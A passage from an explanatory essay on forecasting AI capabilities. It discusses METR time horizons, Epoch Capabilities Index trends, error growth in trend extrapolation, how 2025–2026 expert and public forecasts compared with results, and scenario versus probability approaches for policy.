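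Their model also estimates each AI's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a better record of ability on software tasks than of task length. For a forecaster, whether ability will keep rising is then a separate question from what task length a given ability corresponds to.

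The link between the time a task takes people and its difficulty may be weaker outside software. METR found exponential trends in other fields too, with very different time horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Whether the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed slope

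The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures ability without converting it into human time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, introduced its method, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. The method can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't build in any trend over time. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

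Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, compared their predictions with later results, then added one more result to the early part and repeated the test. This avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison, because each curve is tested on data that was not used to fit it.

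On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

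However, this study could not have found a plateau, because all eight candidate curves grow without limit, and the slowest is a straight line. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it did not test whether an S-curve with a high ceiling would have predicted the later results equally well.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its estimates of ECI growth to 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models ends in February 2025 and, if extended, would have reached about 144 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. A forecaster who extended the old line would therefore have been too low by nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

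The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Even with all the data available, researchers using different methods can disagree by months about when a trend changed.

There are also signs of further acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's September trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, which puts the score at the top of the range. But Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an earlier article (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and 169 in the November newsletter.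 A shift of that size could account for half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point.

### The case for extending the trend

Despite these problems, the trend's continuation through several changes of method is a good argument for extending it. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved from training larger models on more text to training them to follow instructions, and then to reinforcement learning for reasoning. At a doubling time of seven months, time horizons doubled about 12 times over this period, an increase of several thousandfold. METR's 15 leading models stayed close to a single line throughout.

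If the trend had depended on one method, it should have slowed when that method reached its limits. It continued, which suggests a more general cause, such as steady growth in compute and research effort, with many separate improvements averaging out. From 2024 onwards, growth became faster than the trend. People who predicted a plateau in any of those years were wrong, and even those who extended the exponential predicted too little growth.

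A forecaster can estimate roughly how far to trust this record by again treating every success rate as equally likely at the start, and assuming that each doubling carries the same risk of a lasting slowdown. After 12 doublings without a slowdown, the chance that the next one also goes smoothly is 13/14, or 93%, and the chance that the next 12 all do is 13/25, or 52%. Twelve doublings take seven years at the old rate but only 3.6 years at tenfold a year, so the record becomes a poor guide sooner when progress is faster.

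Even this may be too optimistic. People pay most attention to trends that have lasted, and if performance is approaching a limit, each doubling would be less likely than the one before. The record also contains only a few major changes of method, which is a small sample for predicting whether another will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues interpret the same history as a series of breakthroughs that nobody can count on. The smooth trend makes an imminent plateau unlikely, but it isn't enough to show which of these two interpretations will hold over a decade.

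### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly a trend-based forecast loses accuracy. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. The same model can describe the logarithm of a time horizon.

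If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past years in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the drift is the larger of the two.

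The table applies this formula to a seven-year record of a time horizon that doubles every seven months. The standard deviation of the yearly shocks, half a doubling, is invented.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of growth | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3x | 1.8x to 6x |
| 5 | 380x | 72x to 2,000x |
| 10 | 145,000x | 8,700x to 2.4 million x |

The top of the range is about 3 times the bottom after one year, 28 times after five and 275 times after ten. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted, once they allowed for correlation between shocks in successive years.

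The ranges in the table are wide, but they exclude a plateau because the formula assumes that the drift and the typical size of the shocks never change. Under that assumption, five years without growth would be almost six standard deviations below the central forecast, which makes it practically impossible. A plateau is a structural change in which the drift itself falls to near zero, and the formula gives no probability for that. The ECI's slope rose from 6 to 14 points a year, which shows that the drift of an AI trend can change, though in that case it increased.

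A forecaster has to estimate the chance of a structural change separately and add it to the range. The calculation based on 12 smooth doublings gives about a 40% chance of a lasting slowdown within five years at the old rate. Such a slowdown would make the lower limit of 72x far too high. A better estimate would need evidence about what drives the trend. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but that finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, according to a summary by Globaia.

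## How past forecasts fared and how forecasters now state uncertainty

If nobody can reliably predict long-run AI performance, past forecasts should contain large errors that the forecasters could not have avoided. They do contain large errors, but it is less clear how many were unavoidable.

### What CSET expected bigger budgets to buy

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), an early example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, estimated how spending more on computation would affect the pass rate of AI-generated computer programs. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. The paper extended this trend and projected a pass rate of about 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. Each further tenfold increase in spending would remove about a fifth of the remaining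 failures.

The record pass rate was already above these figures when CSET published them, because users had found inventive ways to apply existing models. Most progress since then has been on harder tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The best score on that test rose from 55% in late 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 accounted for more than half of that gain. If CSET's trend applied to this test, the gain would have required a budget several thousand times as large, though the comparison is only rough.

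Lohn also saw signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but Epoch AI (2026) still puts it at fivefold a year since 2020. The projection described what money would buy if developers kept the same approach, so it was not exactly wrong. But anyone who used it to forecast AI's capabilities would have been far too pessimistic, because developers and users found better approaches.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

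Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

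Many of these forecasts come from a regular survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel, known as LEAP, includes 339 experts, and the survey also covers superforecasters and members of the public. One question asked for the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark at three future dates. The table compares the answers with the results that Todd and Epoch AI report. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the score would fall below the range shown and a 25% chance that it would fall above it.

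| Forecast for the end of | Median expert | Experts' middle 50% range | Median member of the public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was just inside the experts' range, but their later forecasts were much worse. The median expert gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score would pass 93% by the end of 2030. It passed 93% more than four years before that date.

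Todd was also on the panel and reports having forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the survey asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was really for 2025, it was only nine points too low.

Forecasts of programming ability were too low as well, though the size of the error is uncertain. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 53% would be eight.

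In spring 2026, LEAP asked what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters were slightly closer than experts, and the two groups had made similar forecasts for FrontierMath, so Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question.

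One apparent underestimate came from a starting figure that was too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But LEAP had given them a figure of 2% for late 2024, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. The forecasters had actually overestimated growth, since they expected AI's share of work to double and it grew by only about 40% on the revised figures.

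The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 28 years before that date. LEAP's experts had been more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

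### How much of the error was correctable

If forecasts are always too low by a similar amount, forecasters can correct this bias by raising their estimates. Suppose five forecasts are too low by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points. Adding 10 points to each leaves no error larger than 2. If the errors were scattered between 12 points too low and 12 too high, adding the same amount to each forecast would not help. Only scattered errors support the claim that AI progress is inherently unpredictable.

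Todd identifies two correctable mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, Todd often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also thought about progress in percentage points instead of odds. On a difficult benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting these mistakes.

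The FrontierMath results show that such corrections have limits. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, so the odds of success nearly tripled in eight and a half months. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been about 67% in mid-September 2026, but it was 94%. A forecaster who knew the latest results and used the right scale would still have predicted a score about 27 points too low.

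Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, at 88%, and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark, at 62% against a result of 82%. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

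Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports forecasting too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to what the index would reach if its recent growth continued. The best model had reached 174 by November, although Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index in the meantime.

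Another group was too optimistic about most measures. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They treated 2027 as the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

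The choice of measure matters even more for real work. Naam found that the task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work at an 80% success rate. Raising every forecast would therefore have improved LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts but made the *AI 2027* forecast worse.

The errors also share causes, such as the faster progress that came with reasoning models, which affected forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons. Ten forecasts that failed for that reason are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. They show that forecasters were slow to recognise a change of trend, and the same could happen if progress slows.

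Some older evidence suggests that the bias is specific to AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament that included questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and neither group beat simple algorithms.

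### Why short-term accuracy says little about a plateau

Almost all of these results concern forecasts made one to three years ahead. Someone who expects a plateau in 2032 and someone who expects none can make identical forecasts for 2026, so the results for 2026 give no reason to prefer either view. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later.

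Underestimates also become apparent before overestimates in forecasts for distant years. Forecasters know that a forecast for 2030 was too low as soon as a record score passes it, but they can't be certain that one was too high until the end of 2030. A tally in 2026 of failed forecasts for 2030 will therefore contain only underestimates, even if half the forecasts eventually prove too high.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that too few forecasts have been settled to judge how well calibrated the field is. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many settled forecasts. The results of long-range surveys also depend heavily on wording. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047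 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task had been 2060.

Expert opinion can change even faster. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes how many experts pushed back their expected dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward within months when AI agents improved. Wiblin also notes that people have repeatedly been wrong in predicting that AI was about to hit a wall, though those errors are weak evidence about the 2030s.

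### Four plausible scenarios and no probabilities

Faced with this record, some forecasters decline to give probabilities. The four OECD scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues, meant to inform policy discussion, describe what AI could do in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month, but it still struggles to learn on the job and handle messy real-world situations.

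Scenarios can describe combinations of strengths and weaknesses that a single number would hide. Hobbs and colleagues include scenarios in which AI is highly capable but forgetful, or capable only in digital work. A government could use these to check whether a policy depends on AI improving at everything at once.

The scenarios don't include the probability of each outcome. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if progress accelerates and achieve nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. But "plausible" could mean 2% or 40%, so officials have to estimate the probability themselves, probably with less expertise than the people who wrote the scenarios.

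The lack of probabilities also makes it hard to say how new evidence should change the assessment. A year of further progress has made the OECD's lowest scenario, in which AI stalls at its 2025 level, very unlikely as written, although AI could still stall at the higher level of late 2026. Readers have to work out for themselves how this changes the likelihood of the other three scenarios.

The usual defence of avoiding numbers is that experts don't know enough to give meaningful ones, and that a precise figure would conceal this. LEAP shows how easily a number can mislead. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance of a near-plateau ("slow" progress) by 2030 and a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the experts were answering a question about how the panel would describe progress in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its presentation of the results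 after criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The figures are better read as the share of panellists expected to choose each description. An expert who was sure that exactly 28% of the panel would choose "slow" would have answered 28%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

### Probabilities that change quickly

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, takes the opposite approach and publishes dates and probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". Numbers let other people see when a forecast has failed, and the group has changed its own several times in 2026:

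- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates were only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident".
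- In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the member who expected rapid progress most had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029.

These dates depend partly on judgements that are hard to check. In April, Kokotajlo cut the estimated time horizon needed for automated programming from three years to one because a new model was so impressive. Kokotajlo also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

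The November revision followed METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

A large revision can be the right response to such a surprise. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought the speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Seeing the speed-up should then reduce the forecaster's confidence in the model to about 35%. The August forecast may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but its probabilities took too little account of the chance that the model was wrong.

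The group used several methods for its new forecast. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of an AI that could replace the best researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, but only a small part of that model's output happened to fit, and the model as a whole had failed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

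Other forecasters give very different numbers. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median date, if that happened, was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. Lifland and colleagues think something similar may well happen before 2028. The definitions differ and the LEAP survey came six months earlier, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. A reader who saw only one of these forecasts would be misled about how much is known.

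### Extrapolation with conditions

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extends current trends and states the conditions for them to continue. If investment keeps growing, it expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI considers the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend to be a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI automating much of its own development.

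A decision-maker can monitor these conditions separately. If investment falls, the forecast for compute should fall too, even if no model has yet performed worse than expected. Chip supply also limits how long the extrapolation can hold. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the installed capacity of leading AI chips was growing 2.3-fold. One of the largest training runs used about 2.5% of that capacity. If both trends continued, a single run would need all of it after about five to seven years. Training compute would then have to grow more slowly unless chip production sped up.

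Conditions can also make a forecast hard to disprove. If investment collapses and AI stalls, Epoch AI's forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition won't have been met. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they urge companies and governments to bring one about, which would leave their dates untested.

Epoch AI calls its extrapolation a minimal baseline because it covers only tasks at which AI is already improving. It gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without human help as an example of a task that showed little improvement. A year later, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Epoch AI was right that its method could not predict such advances, but a reader who treated the baseline as a best guess would have missed one of the most important developments of 2026. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and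 Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

### What a decision-maker needs from a forecast

The dispute over whether to use scenarios or probabilities is partly about how precise a probability must be to be useful. In the example of the $1 billion preparations, a 35–65% chance of acceleration would justify the spending, because the whole range is above 10%. If the preparations cost $5 billion, they would be worthwhile at 65% but not at 35%, so the government would need a better estimate. A rough range is therefore often more useful than an exact figure or no figure, provided that forecasters explain how they arrived at it.

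Sarma and colleagues point out that officials can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance of an event, even a well-calibrated one, whether anything they do would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. A government considering limits on chip exports, for example, needs one forecast with the limits and another without them.

They would also use forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for an invasion they consider unlikely. On this view, a scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and has had too little preparation. Exact probabilities then matter less, but no government can prepare for everything, so choosing between two plausible scenarios still requires at least an implicit judgement about which is more likely.

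Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. One example is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help. Such a trigger works only if someone can test for it, and METR's current tasks are too short for that.
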